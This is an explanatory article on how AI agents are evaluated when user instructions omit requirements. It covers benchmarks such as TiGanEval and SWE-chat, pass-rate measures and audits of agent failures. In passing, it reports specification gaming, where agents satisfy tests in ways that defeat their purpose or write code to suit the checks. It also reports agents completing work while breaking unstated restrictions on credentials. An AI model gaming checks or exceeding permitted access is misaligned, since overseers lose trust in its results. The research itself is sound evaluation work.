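# Explicit instructions and implicit requirements in the evaluation of AI agents

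## What the user says, what the user needs and what the test checks

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task over many steps, for example by editing files or running commands. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions in text, an agent can repair a program, book a flight or clear out a folder, and the effects remain after the conversation ends. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and working loop. The instruction is the text that the agent receives as its task, and the environment is the set of files, records, programs and services that it can inspect and change.

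Researchers and companies measure agents on benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with fixed criteria for success. When the agent stops, a grader, which may be a set of automatic tests, a list of rules, a person or a second language model, decides whether the work passes. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. Each task is a GitHub issue, which is a bug report or change request filed with a public software project. The agent edits the project's code, and the grader runs the project's tests. The work passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already passed. A well-made task also has a reference solution, which is known to be correct and proves that the task can be solved.

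This type of grader checks the state of the environment rather than the agent's own account. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Evaluators usually summarize the results as a pass rate, the share of tasks the agent passes. Because the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, they often run several attempts. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes all three of three attempts only about 42% of the time, but passes at least one about 98% of the time. Readers therefore need to know which of these rates a published figure is before they can interpret it.

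### Three sets of requirements

Every evaluation of an AI agent involves three sets of requirements. The true requirements are everything the finished work must satisfy to meet the user's needs. The stated requirements are those in the instruction, which may be incomplete or wrong. The tested requirements are those the grader checks. An implicit requirement is a true requirement that the instruction leaves out.

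*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) defines each true requirement as a function r(x), which equals 1 if the environment's state x satisfies the requirement and 0 if it does not. The value of the finished work is the product of these functions, so it is 1 if the work meets every requirement and 0 if it misses even one.

The running example is an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The user asks the agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so a module that simply pays again will charge many customers twice. The user needs the shop to charge for each order exactly once, but did not write that in the request.

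For the third list, suppose a colleague who understands the problem the same way writes tests for the module. The tests simulate a payment that never reaches the bank, check that the module tries again, and look for the module in a file called retry.py.

| Requirement | Did the user state it? | Does the user need it? | Do the tests check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again when a payment never went through | Yes | Yes | Yes |
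| Charge each order exactly once | No | Yes | No |
| Pay again for every order that timed out | Yes | No | No |
| Put the module in a file called retry.py | No | No | Yes |

Only the top row is unproblematic. The user needs the charge to happen only once but doesn't say so, and an agent that treats the instruction as its whole objective will miss this requirement. Liu and colleagues call the difference between the stated and the true requirements the specification gap.

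The user's explicit instructions can also contribute to the gap. The user who says "Pay again" assumes that a timeout means the payment failed, but the logs contradict this. In another of the paper's tasks, the user proposes splitting a piece of SQL, the standard database language, at every comma, although some of the quoted values contain commas. An agent that follows this proposal will split those values too.

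The file name is tested but not needed. Real benchmarks have the same fault. According to Anthropic, an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found that a task could call for a script without specifying a location, while the tests required a particular one. Anthropic's rule is that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. This is fair to the agent, but a benchmark that states every tested requirement cannot measure how the agent copes when the instruction is incomplete, as it usually is in real work. Liu and colleagues accept unstated requirements in their own benchmark, TiGanEval, as long as the agent can discover each one in the environment.

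A test's result can also conflict with the user's interests. In an airline-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the task as written, although Anthropic judged that it had found the customer a better solution. Whether the result was correct depends on whose needs count, since the airline might well want its policy to hold.

The module also needs to charge customers only once, but the colleague's tests don't check this. They never simulate a payment that succeeded but whose response was lost, so a module that charges customers twice passes them all. *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". According to the paper, AI widens this gap because models produce code faster than people can review it, and because the code usually looks right and often passes a few tests whether or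 not it is correct. An agent may also satisfy the tests in a way that defeats their purpose, which researchers call specification gaming.

### Where the missing information is

Implicit requirements differ in where an agent could find them, and that decides what a good agent should do about them.

Some implicit requirements can be found in the environment. The payment logs are in the project, and an agent that reads them before writing any code can see that most timed-out orders are already paid.

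Other requests rest on expectations that nearly everyone shares. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) presents 205 scenarios built around such requests. A user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space does not want it to delete active projects or files that have no backup. Someone who asks it to forward a project email thread to a new vendor expects it to remove internal remarks about pricing first. A user who asks it to turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment may still want to receive calls from emergency contacts. Test authors can easily invent such expectations, so two independent experts checked each scenario for requirements that reflected only the author's own habits.

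An agent often needs to combine facts about the environment with common expectations. For example, it can look up whether a file has a backup, but it needs common sense to know that it should check before deleting the file. Similarly, in the payment case, the logs show the earlier charge but contain no rule that customers should not pay twice. An inferable requirement is an implicit requirement that a competent worker could work out from the environment or from common expectations, without asking anyone.

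Some information is known only to the user. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for removing details from benchmark tasks, gives two examples. A request to list the "top customers" could mean top by revenue or by number of orders, and a request to book a "reasonable" flight depends on the user's budget. If nobody has recorded the answer, the agent can't find it by searching and has to ask or guess.

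Sometimes users have not yet worked out what they need. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes an invented episode in which a manager asks for someone on the team to "look into" a client account called Henderson by Friday. A colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager replies that this was not what was needed, but cannot say what was. Over two more exchanges, the request becomes a call to the client and then a short summary for a meeting. The manager could not have worded the original request better, having not yet formed the intention. A clarifying question at the start would probably have failed too. The risk analysis helped by giving the manager something to react to. Because the episode is invented, it does not show how often this happens.

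### Missing, ambiguous and mistaken instructions

An underspecified instruction leaves out at least one true requirement, while an ambiguous one can be read in several ways. In Pu and colleagues' distinction, each reading of an ambiguous request leads to a different but potentially complete answer, whereas a request that lacks critical information cannot succeed until the agent obtains it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), however, uses "underspecification" for both. For each task, it has one version in which the goal is ambiguous and one in which the goal is missing, and it does the same for the context and the constraints.

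In one of their examples, the user originally asks for a precise line count of a file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the user asks for "a suitable summary", and in the version with a missing goal, the user identifies the file but names no deliverable. The original version of a sales-report task specifies the authoritative data source. The ambiguous version refers only to the available sources, and the missing version omits both the guidance on sources and the details of how to submit the report.

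Mistaken instructions are a separate problem. They may be clear and even look complete, but they ask for something that will not serve the user. The payment instruction is underspecified and mistaken, but hardly ambiguous.

Findings are mixed on whether missing or vague information is harder on an agent. Huang and colleagues found that missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, for goals, context and constraints alike. By contrast, when Pu and colleagues compared methods of removing details with one model, Gemini 3 Flash, they noticed that vague replacements such as "the file" could be especially damaging because the agent made a confident wrong assumption, while a deletion sometimes left a gap that the agent could notice. The results may differ because Huang and colleagues also edited the descriptions and outputs of the agent's tools, so their agents had fewer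 places to look for the missing information.

Deleting a detail from a request does not always make the request look incomplete. If someone who wants all users aged 18 to 34 writes only "Find me all users", the request is complete and sensible, but it asks for something else. Pu and colleagues treat such cases as new tasks and filter them out of their benchmark. That is reasonable for a benchmark about noticing gaps, but real users can make this mistake as easily as any other, and the agent cannot detect it from the wording.

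### Why people leave things out

People normally leave things out in conversation and are usually still understood. In *Logic and Conversation*, Paul Grice (1975) described talk as a cooperative activity in which each participant is expected to contribute what the shared purpose requires at that point. His two maxims of quantity are that speakers should be as informative as the current purpose requires, and no more informative than that. Grice called the second maxim disputable, since saying too much might only waste time, but he added that surplus detail can mislead listeners who look for its point. He compared conversation to repairing a car, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

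Listeners infer what a speaker leaves unsaid. In one of Grice's examples, a man standing beside a stalled car says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said that the garage is open or has petrol to sell, but the driver infers both because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant. In the same way, a user who asks an agent to remove old documents does not add "except the ones I am working on". Grice mostly discussed statements, but he wrote that his scheme should extend to directing what other people do, so applying it to instructions fits his purpose.

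His account also shows where instructions to an agent are likely to fail. To recover what a speaker left unsaid, the listener relies on the meaning of the words, the cooperative principle, the context and general background knowledge. Grice adds that both parties must have access to all of this, and both must know or assume that they do. Unlike a colleague who sat through last week's meeting, an agent that starts a new session with a folder of code often lacks this shared background, and the user may go on talking to it as if it had it.

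A second difficulty is that users may omit details because they do not know them. Grice's maxims cover this less well, since they explain why people omit what they know and expect the listener to fill in. The user in the payment example does not know that customers have already paid. Pu and colleagues observe that people with complex tasks may not know which details are necessary, and Huang and colleagues add that they may lack the time or expertise to supply them. Grice came close to this point when he remarked that speakers often cannot tell how a listener will use their information, and so cannot foresee every further question.

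In conversation, a vague answer often shows that the speaker does not know more. In Grice's example, someone asked where a friend lives replies "Somewhere in the South of France", and the listener concludes that the speaker does not know the town, since a cooperative speaker would have named it. But when an instruction does not mention double charges, the reader cannot tell whether the user thought the point too obvious to mention or never thought of it.

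### How often first instructions are incomplete

The best evidence on frequency comes from programming, where sessions with agents leave a written record. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collects sessions from developers who install Entire.io, an open-source logging tool, and let it publish their transcripts alongside their code. By September 2026 the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories, with over 229,000 user prompts.

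Liu and colleagues drew 100 of these sessions at random, with an average of 17.11 user turns each, and had people annotate them in two stages. The annotators first marked an opening instruction as incomplete if an important requirement about the scope, implementation, checking or delivery of the work appeared only later. In the incomplete sessions, they then set aside empty replies such as "continue" and judged whether the agent could reasonably have inferred each remaining new requirement before the user stated it. They judged 56% of the opening instructions incomplete and 52.49% of the useful later requirements inferable.

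Liu and colleagues summarise the second figure by saying that the requirements could have been inferred from the project, but the annotators counted anything the session had revealed up to that point, including error messages and the results of the agent's own earlier attempts. The figure therefore does not mean that an agent could have known half of the missing requirements at the start. Hindsight also makes things look more predictable than they were, and the account of the annotation includes no measure of agreement between annotators. With 100 sessions, the 56% has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way. Incomplete first instructions are clearly common, but their exact share is less certain.

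Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, used a language model to classify the information in 718 opening requests from SWE-chat. Of these, 88% contained a statement of the problem and little or nothing else, compared with 7% of 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and its harder relative, SWE-bench Pro. Only 5% of the real requests included the desired behaviour (for a fault) or the motivation (for a new feature). These figures measure which kinds of information are absent, which is not quite the same as counting missing requirements. For example, "Server crashes on empty input, fix it" makes clear that the crashing must stop, but not whether the server should then return an error or an empty result.

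Baumann and colleagues found that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The agent stopped to ask a question in about 3% of turns. When they sorted sessions by the user's behaviour, the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and corrects the details. "Vague requesters", who leave the decisions to the agent, and "mind changers", who switch goals partway, were less common. The users were all early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, so company programmers working on private code may behave differently. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository, and the dataset may be missing work that users abandoned entirely.

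Omitted requirements are one cause of user pushback, but not the largest. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, for moments when a developer visibly objected to what the agent had done. They found 16,118 such moments and had a language model assign causes. Underspecified instructions accounted for 15.36% overall, and for 44.10% of the cases in which the agent had misread the developer's intention. In one such case, the developer asked for pagination, wanting separate pages to click through, and got a page that scrolls forever.

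The classification of causes is rough. Two human annotators agreed on the cause only 65% of the time, and the model could not determine a cause in 26.85% of cases. The 15% is compatible with the 56% from Liu and colleagues, because developers have no reason to object when an agent correctly fills in what they omitted. The most frequent cause, at 36.49%, was an agent's failure to follow an instruction that it had clearly received. Developers in these sessions objected to this more than twice as often as they objected to an agent that had to guess at something they had not written.

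## Comparing results under full and partial instructions

An agent that fails a vaguely worded task might also have failed it if the wording had been clear. Researchers therefore give the same agent the same task twice, once with a full instruction that states every true requirement and once with a partial instruction that leaves some out. The drop in the pass rate from the full to the partial instruction measures the effect of leaving those requirements out.

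### How the experiment works

The experiment starts with a task whose true requirements the researchers know. They prepare the environment, build a grader that checks all the requirements, and write the two instructions. In the payment example, the partial instruction is the user's own request, "Add a retry module to pay again". The full instruction requires the module to retry when a payment never went through and the shop to charge each order exactly once. The agent works on a fresh copy of the project each time. The same grader checks both results, so it checks for double charges even when the instruction did not mention them. The researchers repeat this over many tasks and subtract one pass rate from the other.

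The comparison works only if nothing else changes. In TiGanEval, which has 64 such pairs, Liu and colleagues use the same starting project, general prompt, tools, grader and step limit for both versions. The versions differ in the instruction and in the knowledge of the simulated user, a language model that plays the person who gave the instruction.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made their own vague versions of tasks, because naturally vague tasks might also differ in difficulty from naturally clear ones. They had the language model GPT-4o write a short summary of each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They did not use issues that were vague from the start, because these have no verified complete version to compare with.

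### Three ways to express the loss

Let F be the pass rate under the full instruction, P the pass rate under the partial one, and H the pass rate under the partial one when the agent also gets some help, such as feedback from the user. Then:

- cost of omission = F − P
- share of performance retained = P / F
- share of the loss recovered = (H − P) / (F − P)

The table applies these formulas to three of the models Liu and colleagues tested. The help here is up to three messages in which the simulated user describes what went wrong with the delivered work.

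| Model | F | P | Cost | Retained | H | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 53.1 points | 17% | 29.7% | 35% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 53.1 points | 35% | 62.5% | 65% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 1.6% | 0% | 1.6 points | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6-Sol passed 41 of the 64 tasks under the full instruction and 7 under the partial one, while MiMo-v2.6-Pro passed 52 and 18, respectively. Each model passed 34 fewer tasks under the partial instruction, a drop of 53.1 percentage points (53.2 if calculated from the rounded percentages). But MiMo-v2.6-Pro's partial-instruction total was 35% of its full-instruction total, about twice GPT-5.6-Sol's 17%.

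A simple model shows why the two measures disagree. Suppose an agent carries out a fully described task with probability e and works out the missing requirements with probability i, independently of e. Then F = e and P = e × i. The share retained, P / F, is i, while the drop, F − P, is e × (1 − i), which grows with the agent's skill at carrying out tasks. On these assumptions, the share retained is the better guide to how well an agent infers requirements. The assumptions are rough, since tasks that are hard to carry out may also have requirements that are hard to discover. The drop is of more practical use because it measures how many more tasks in a hundred the agent would have passed if the user had written everything down.

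Both measures also depend on whether the grader counts whole tasks or individual requirements. Each TiGanEval task has five requirements, and an agent that misses any of them fails the task. GPT-5.6-Sol met 88.8% of individual requirements under the full instruction and 48.8% under the partial one, so it retained 55% of its requirement-level score, compared with 17% when counting whole tasks. MiMo-v2.6-Pro retained 74% of its requirement-level score.

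The agents had four chances to submit their work under the partial instruction but only one under the full instruction. Some of the share recovered may therefore come from the extra attempts rather than from what the user told them.

Authors sometimes confuse the share recovered with H / F, the helped result as a share of the full one. Vijayvargiya and colleagues write in one place that some models recover up to 80% of full performance, and in another that they recover up to 80% of the performance gap. These two measures can differ greatly. In the experiments by Pu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 100% of one set of tasks with full instructions, 47% with details missing, and 78% when it could ask questions. H / F was therefore 78%, while the share recovered was 58%.

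### How certain the difference is

With 64 tasks, chance matters. Because the agent attempts the same tasks under both instructions, the right calculation looks at how each task's result changed. Let n be the number of tasks, b the number that the agent passed only under the full instruction, and c the number that it passed only under the partial one. Tasks with the same result both times do not affect the difference. The cost of omission is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

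√( [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n ).

For GPT-5.6-Sol, the published totals of 41 passes under the full instruction and 7 under the partial one give b − c = 34 but do not fix b and c separately. The drop in pass rate is 53.1 points, but its standard error depends on the separate values. If the agent also passed all seven of those tasks under the full instruction, which is plausible but remains an assumption, then b = 34, c = 0 and the standard error is 6.2 points, with a 95% interval of about 41 to 65 points. In the least favourable case, the agent failed all seven under the full instruction, so b = 41, c = 7 and the standard error rises to 8.5 points. A calculation that ignored the pairing would give a standard error of 7.2 points.

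The loss is therefore real, but small differences between models mean little. Among the eight strongest models in TiGanEval, the loss ranges from 53 points to 67 (GLM-5.3-Flash). If we make the same assumption and treat the two models' results as independent, the standard error of that 14-point difference is between eight and nine points. This accounts for the choice of tasks but not for variation between repeated runs. However, when Liu and colleagues ran two models three times, the loss counted by requirement changed by less than two points.

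Vijayvargiya and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also works on pairs. It showed that all six of their models did better when they could interact with a simulated user than with the vague summary alone, and better still with the full issue. The test shows that a difference exists but not how large it is, so a reader still needs the pass rates and an interval.

### What can spoil the comparison

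A full instruction can contain advice as well as requirements. "Charge each order exactly once" is a requirement, while "look up the order in the request log before paying again" is advice on how to meet it. If the full version includes both, the difference between the full and partial results reflects missing advice as well as missing requirements. Vijayvargiya and colleagues deliberately widened the gap in knowledge by adding the developers' discussion of each issue to their full version. Such a discussion can point to the cause of a bug or to a fix. Their simulated user could also name the files that needed changing, which the full version did not list, so an agent given the partial version and this user's help could in principle have outperformed one given the full version.

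In TiGanEval, the partial instruction omits requirements and also includes the user's theory of how to reach the goal. That theory may be wrong, and the starting code already follows it. An agent given this instruction has to notice the missing requirements and also reject the theory if it is wrong. The 53-point difference combines the effects of the omissions and the theory. A third version, with the same omissions but without the theory, would show how much each contributes.

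A drop in success under partial instructions means something different when nobody could have inferred the missing details. Huang and colleagues tested 20 combinations of model and harness, and 76.5% of runs succeeded under full instructions. When the instructions left out the restrictions on what agents were allowed to do, agents completed the work about as often, but none of the 2,880 runs both completed it and respected the restrictions. This suggests that the agents had no way of finding out about the restrictions, but does not prove it, because some of them concerned protected information such as credentials, which a cautious worker might leave alone without being told. Giving the partial instructions to skilled people would help show whether the restrictions could be inferred. Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment either, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted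 as a failure.

TiGanEval avoids this problem, since the agent can discover every requirement in the project. *Ambig-SWE* instead instructed GPT-4o to write summaries from which a coding agent "would not be able to solve the issue". On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the original wording, and they contained fewer error messages and code fragments than naturally vague issues do. The measured loss in performance is therefore probably larger than developers would see with their own hurried bug reports. However, the issues are public, and *Ambig-SWE* suggests that some models may have done well on the summaries partly because they had seen the solutions in training, which would make the measured loss smaller.

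Part of the drop can come from how the tasks were chosen. For their programming and tool-use tasks, Pu and colleagues kept only those that every reference model had passed under the full instruction at least once in three attempts. They then ran agents on partial versions of these tasks and selected versions in fixed proportions according to the results. The tool-use tasks behind the Opus 4.5 figures included 50 versions that the trial agents always failed, 30 with varying results and 20 that the agents handled reliably, so the fall from 100% to 47% partly reflects that mixture. Choosing tasks by past success also lets in some that a model passed by luck and might fail if it tried again under the same full instruction. Pu and colleagues' programming tasks fit this pattern, since the three models used for selection had passed all of them, but their reported baselines are 88%, 93% and 96%.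 These selection rules suit a benchmark for studying agents' questions, but they make the drop a poor estimate of how much omissions reduce success in ordinary use.

An agent that scores near zero under the full instruction cannot drop much further under the partial one. Gemma-4-31B-it has the smallest drop in the table because it passed only one task under the full instruction and none under the partial one. Liu and colleagues examined 18 failed attempts by Gemma and the smaller Qwen models, and in 14 of them the agent had repeated identical actions or used up its memory by rereading files. Ratios between the two scores are meaningless at this level. Qwen3.8-27B met 0.6% of individual requirements under the full instruction and 5.9% under the partial one, which gives a retention ratio of nearly ten.

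When scores are near the ceiling, two agents may both pass every task with full instructions even though one is much more capable. Partial instructions also require the agent to search records and run experiments, and the weaker agent may fail at that extra work. Its score would then drop more, which would look like poorer judgement about what the user needs.

The full instruction must also state every requirement, or the comparison will underestimate the effect of leaving requirements out. To check this, Liu and colleagues had an auditing agent write a solution from the full instruction and the project alone, without seeing the reference solution, and list every requirement the solution failed. The results support the check at least for programming, where DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fully passed 39 of 40 tasks.

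The information missing from a prompt sometimes concerns what the grader requires more than what the user wants. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests whether language models choose the right response when a person's preferences do not settle what to do. Even a recent model, GPT-6-Astra, did much better when the prompt spelled out what the response had to contain. Its pass rate rose from 50.79% to 94.40% under the same core checks. Many of the responses that originally failed were the right kind but omitted required content, such as a specific enough question. How much this improvement matters to users depends on whether the required content was useful or only what the checker expected.

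Finally, a full instruction is usually longer than a partial one and may have a different layout. *Sample What You Say* (2026), a study of how well models draw random samples, has this problem when it deletes a sentence listing the valid outcomes. The deletion changes both the prompt's content and its format, and the test cannot separate their effects. Extra length can also worsen results under the full instruction, because a model may miss some requirements when it has many to follow.

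### Requirements that models meet without being told

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of length by giving every prompt in their main experiment the same number of requirements. They studied single responses, not agents, in three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task they collected 20 plausible requirements from existing prompts, a model's suggestions and an analysis of errors. The requirements for travel advice, for example, included mentioning visa rules and warning about weather that could disrupt an activity.

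Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements. The team rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. They checked every response against all 20 requirements, using short programs or a judging model. A human reviewer agreed with the judging model 95.6% of the time.

On average, the three models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt left it out. But in 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its responses. The average rate at which models met unstated requirements is higher than 41.1%, because that figure includes only near-perfect guessing. Models guessed format requirements most reliably, at 70.7%, compared with 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only to some inputs.

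Developers easily overlook conditional requirements too. Suppose a requirement applies to 20% of inputs and the model violates it on half of those. A violation then appears in one response in ten, and the chance of seeing none in n responses is 0.9^n. A developer would have to read 29 responses to have a 95% chance of finding the problem, even if they recognised every violation.

A model may also stop meeting a requirement it had guessed correctly when the prompt's wording or the model version changes. Across prompts, the rate at which models met an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice the figure for stated ones. The contrast was greater after requirements that conflicted with one another were excluded, with a standard deviation of 7 to 8 points for unstated requirements and 0.8 for stated ones. When a new version of GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3 replaced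 an old one, performance fell by more than 20 points on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. After one minor update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A developer who had relied on the old behaviour would have had no warning, because the prompt had not changed.

Models still missed some requirements when the prompt stated all of them. When prompts stated one requirement at a time, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, such as explaining error handling while keeping the text accessible to beginners, but models also met many requirements less often when there was no obvious conflict.

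Yang and colleagues repeated the work on health advice and lesson planning and included a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. As in the first three tasks, models met more of the stated requirements (83.6%) than the unstated ones (59.5%). They guessed 25.1% of the unstated requirements almost perfectly, well below the earlier 41.1%, so the earlier figure should not be assumed to hold for other kinds of work. All of these models are now old, and current ones may cope better with long lists of requirements.

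The team also ran one test with a coding agent that builds websites. The original prompt listed 25 requirements, and the agent met 44.1% of them. A search procedure then tried different selections of these requirements and settled on a prompt less than a third as long. With that prompt, the agent met 47.4% of the same 25 requirements, about 3 points more. The result comes from one prompt and one small model. The procedure could also test omissions before settling on them, which a user writing a single request cannot do.

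## Inferring unstated requirements from the working environment

Comparing full and partial instructions shows how much less often an agent succeeds when the user leaves something out. It cannot show whether the agent overlooked evidence or had none to find. A benchmark that tests inference alone must therefore leave evidence of every implicit requirement in the environment, without stating the requirement outright in any file. In the payment example, the request logs provide this evidence, and the agent could only guess without them. If the project also contained a note reading "charge each order exactly once", the task would only test whether the agent reads notes.

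### Hiding the requirement and leaving the evidence

Liu and colleagues designed TiGanEval to meet both conditions. It has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, such as machine-learning experiments and studies of how devices perform. Each task has five requirements. The partial instruction covers none of them in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%.

Four agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made the first versions by converting tasks whose instructions were already complete. A Planner listed the requirements, invented a user who understood only part of the problem, and assigned each unstated requirement a record, replay or experiment that would reveal it. A Builder wrote the complete solution, then deleted everything in the project that stated the design but kept raw records of past runs. An Auditor searched for leaks and checked that the remaining evidence pointed to one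 required behaviour. A Calibrator ran agents on the task and read their transcripts. If an agent succeeded early, the Calibrator traced where it had learned each unstated requirement, to determine whether it had legitimately discovered the requirement in the records or had written code to suit the checks.

Human experts then reviewed every task and repaired any in which the requirements, grader and feedback disagreed, an instruction was implausible, the evidence allowed more than one behaviour, or a visible file gave away a requirement. The grader runs the finished work on private data that isn't in any visible record, so copying recorded results doesn't help.

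In one task, a user named Marek wants a nightly check of whether a company's online services still have their approved settings. An earlier script reported that every service had changed, when the machines had only listed their settings in a different order. In his message, Marek states one requirement, that neither the order of the settings nor a missing reading should count as a change. He does not say that a fault lasting several nights should keep a single record, or that one that clears and later returns needs a new record. He also does not say how to calculate the compliance figure or what to delete along with an old baseline.

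The evidence for these requirements is in a README file, a shared module and four recorded runs. The recordings show the record numbers and the dates on which the check first saw each fault, so an agent can infer that a continuing fault keeps its record. Some evidence can come close to stating a requirement outright. Part of the evidence for the compliance figure is a definition in the README, and an agent that uses it has recognised that the definition matters but has hardly had to infer it.

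### What agents infer before they receive feedback

Liu and colleagues ran each agent under three conditions. In the literal condition, the agent got the partial instruction and a general prompt telling it to treat the user's explicit requests as the complete specification. In the partial condition, it got the same instruction, but the prompt described the user's messages as evidence, warned that the user might be wrong about causes, and told the agent to inspect the project and run experiments. The full condition combined the second prompt with the full instruction. Agents in the partial condition therefore received a hint that few users would think to give, and they might have inferred less without it.

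Under the full instruction, the eight strongest models passed between 60.9% and 82.8% of tasks. Under the partial condition, their first submissions passed between 3.1% and 28.1%, a drop of 53 to 67 percentage points for each model. Liu and colleagues use the literal condition as a control to isolate the contribution of inference. The models still met 15.7 to 34.1 percentage points more of the individual requirements under the partial condition than under the literal one.

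The literal scores are too high for that, though. An agent that met only the requirements in the partial instructions would score about 14%. The eight models met between 25.9% and 50.3% of requirements under the literal condition, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 12 of the 64 tasks completely. Some agents may have inferred requirements even though they were told not to. Others may have met them through good programming habits, without using the evidence.

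An agent can appear to complete a task while supplying missing information from its own knowledge instead of from anything it saw. *EVIDENT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate websites, therefore checks separately whether the agent completed the task, whether it observed the relevant evidence, and whether that evidence supports its claims. Adding a condition to TiGanEval that gives agents the partial instruction without the evidence would show how many requirements they can meet from general knowledge.

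### Learning from consequences

Under the literal and partial conditions, agents can submit up to four times. After a failed submission, the grader picks the most important violated requirement, and the simulated user complains about the consequences of that violation without seeing the score or the list of requirements.

Most of the progress after the first submission came from responding to these complaints. The eight models met at most 17.6% of the remaining unstated requirements before feedback reported them, but fixed between 37.0% and 58.7% of the reported ones by the next submission. After four submissions, the models passed between 23.4% and 62.5% of tasks, and each still passed fewer than it did in a single submission with the full instruction.

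When a user complains about a symptom, the agent has to work out the rule behind it. In one task, the user reports that a program did not return its network connection after reading a response, which could eventually leave no connections available. The requirement also covers reads that fail and reads that the caller abandons halfway, and it forbids any further reads once the connection is closed, so an agent that fixes only the reported case will fail again. Across the eight models, 40% of reported requirements remained unmet after two further submissions, but the same models met 84% of these when the full instruction stated the rule. The models could evidently write the code, but they did not work out from the complaint what it had to do.

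On Marek's task, Kimi-K3 met three of the five requirements in its first submission, including two it had found in the records. GPT-5.6-Luna at first met only the stated requirement, but after three complaints it had met all five. None of the complaints concerned faults that clear and return, but Luna met that requirement too, because it repaired the duplicate records by adopting the project's own rules for records, which also covered such faults. GPT-5.6-Sol met two requirements at the start and never met another. It removed the first reported symptom, encountered a second symptom of the same missing rule, and then twice resubmitted its work unchanged.

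Research tasks were harder than software tasks under every condition. Averaged over the eight models, success on software tasks fell from 89.1% with the full instruction to 22.8% on the first submission with the partial one. On research tasks it fell from 49.0% to 3.1%. Software lost more percentage points only because research scores started lower; agents kept about a quarter of their success rate on software and about a sixteenth on research. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the kind of evidence each type of task produces. When an agent violates a software requirement, a replay usually prints incorrect output. But an experiment that ignores an unstated research requirement, such as the range of values to test or the need for a control group, still runs without an error.

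Liu and colleagues also tested whether adding a plan mode to the harness would help. In this mode, the agent first investigates the project without editing it and writes a plan, then carries the plan out. None of the three models passed more tasks this way. Luna passed two tasks with or without it, Kimi-K3 fell from 14 to 11, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 16 to 14. These differences are small, but the share of individual requirements met also fell by 13.5 percentage points for Kimi-K3 and 11.3 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, well beyond the variation between repeated DeepSeek runs. The agents often stopped exploring too early, then followed a plan that covered only part of the task. Liu and colleagues tested only one simple plan mode, and a design that made agents collect more evidence before planning might do better.

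### How agents mishandle the evidence

To find out why agents fail, Liu and colleagues audited 100 failed attempts under the partial condition and gave each one a main cause.

| Main cause of failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent made up a rule where the project documents a different one | 25 |
| The agent's own replay printed the violation, but no repair followed | 21 |
| The agent repaired the reported case and not the rule behind it | 11 |
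| The agent followed the user's mistaken belief against the records | 10 |
| The agent never ran the test that would have settled the question | 5 |
| A repair broke a requirement that the work had already met | 4 |
| The agent repeated identical actions, exhausted its budget or otherwise broke down | 24 |

The top five rows, which cover 72 of the 100 audited attempts, are failures to use evidence properly. The share would be higher for capable models alone, because the audit covers all twelve models in the study, including four small ones that account for 18 of the attempts and 14 of the breakdowns. The eight stronger models made the other 82 attempts, and at least 68 of those (83%) involved mishandled evidence.

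The agents rarely lacked evidence. In the two largest groups, the agent either overrode a documented project rule or ignored a violation printed on its own screen. More searching would not have helped much in these cases, because the agent needed to change its mind based on the evidence it already had.

This pattern may depend on the size of the environment. Marek's project contains only a handful of files, so an agent will almost certainly come across the relevant ones. In *WorkWorlds* (2026), agents found sufficient evidence 72.8% of the time in a company environment that existed before the task and 90.4% of the time in one built around the task. Once they had the evidence, they passed similar shares of the criteria (84.2% and 82.7%, respectively). Synthesised tasks such as those in TiGanEval therefore probably make evidence easier to find than it is in ordinary work, and the audit may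 understate how often agents fail to find it.

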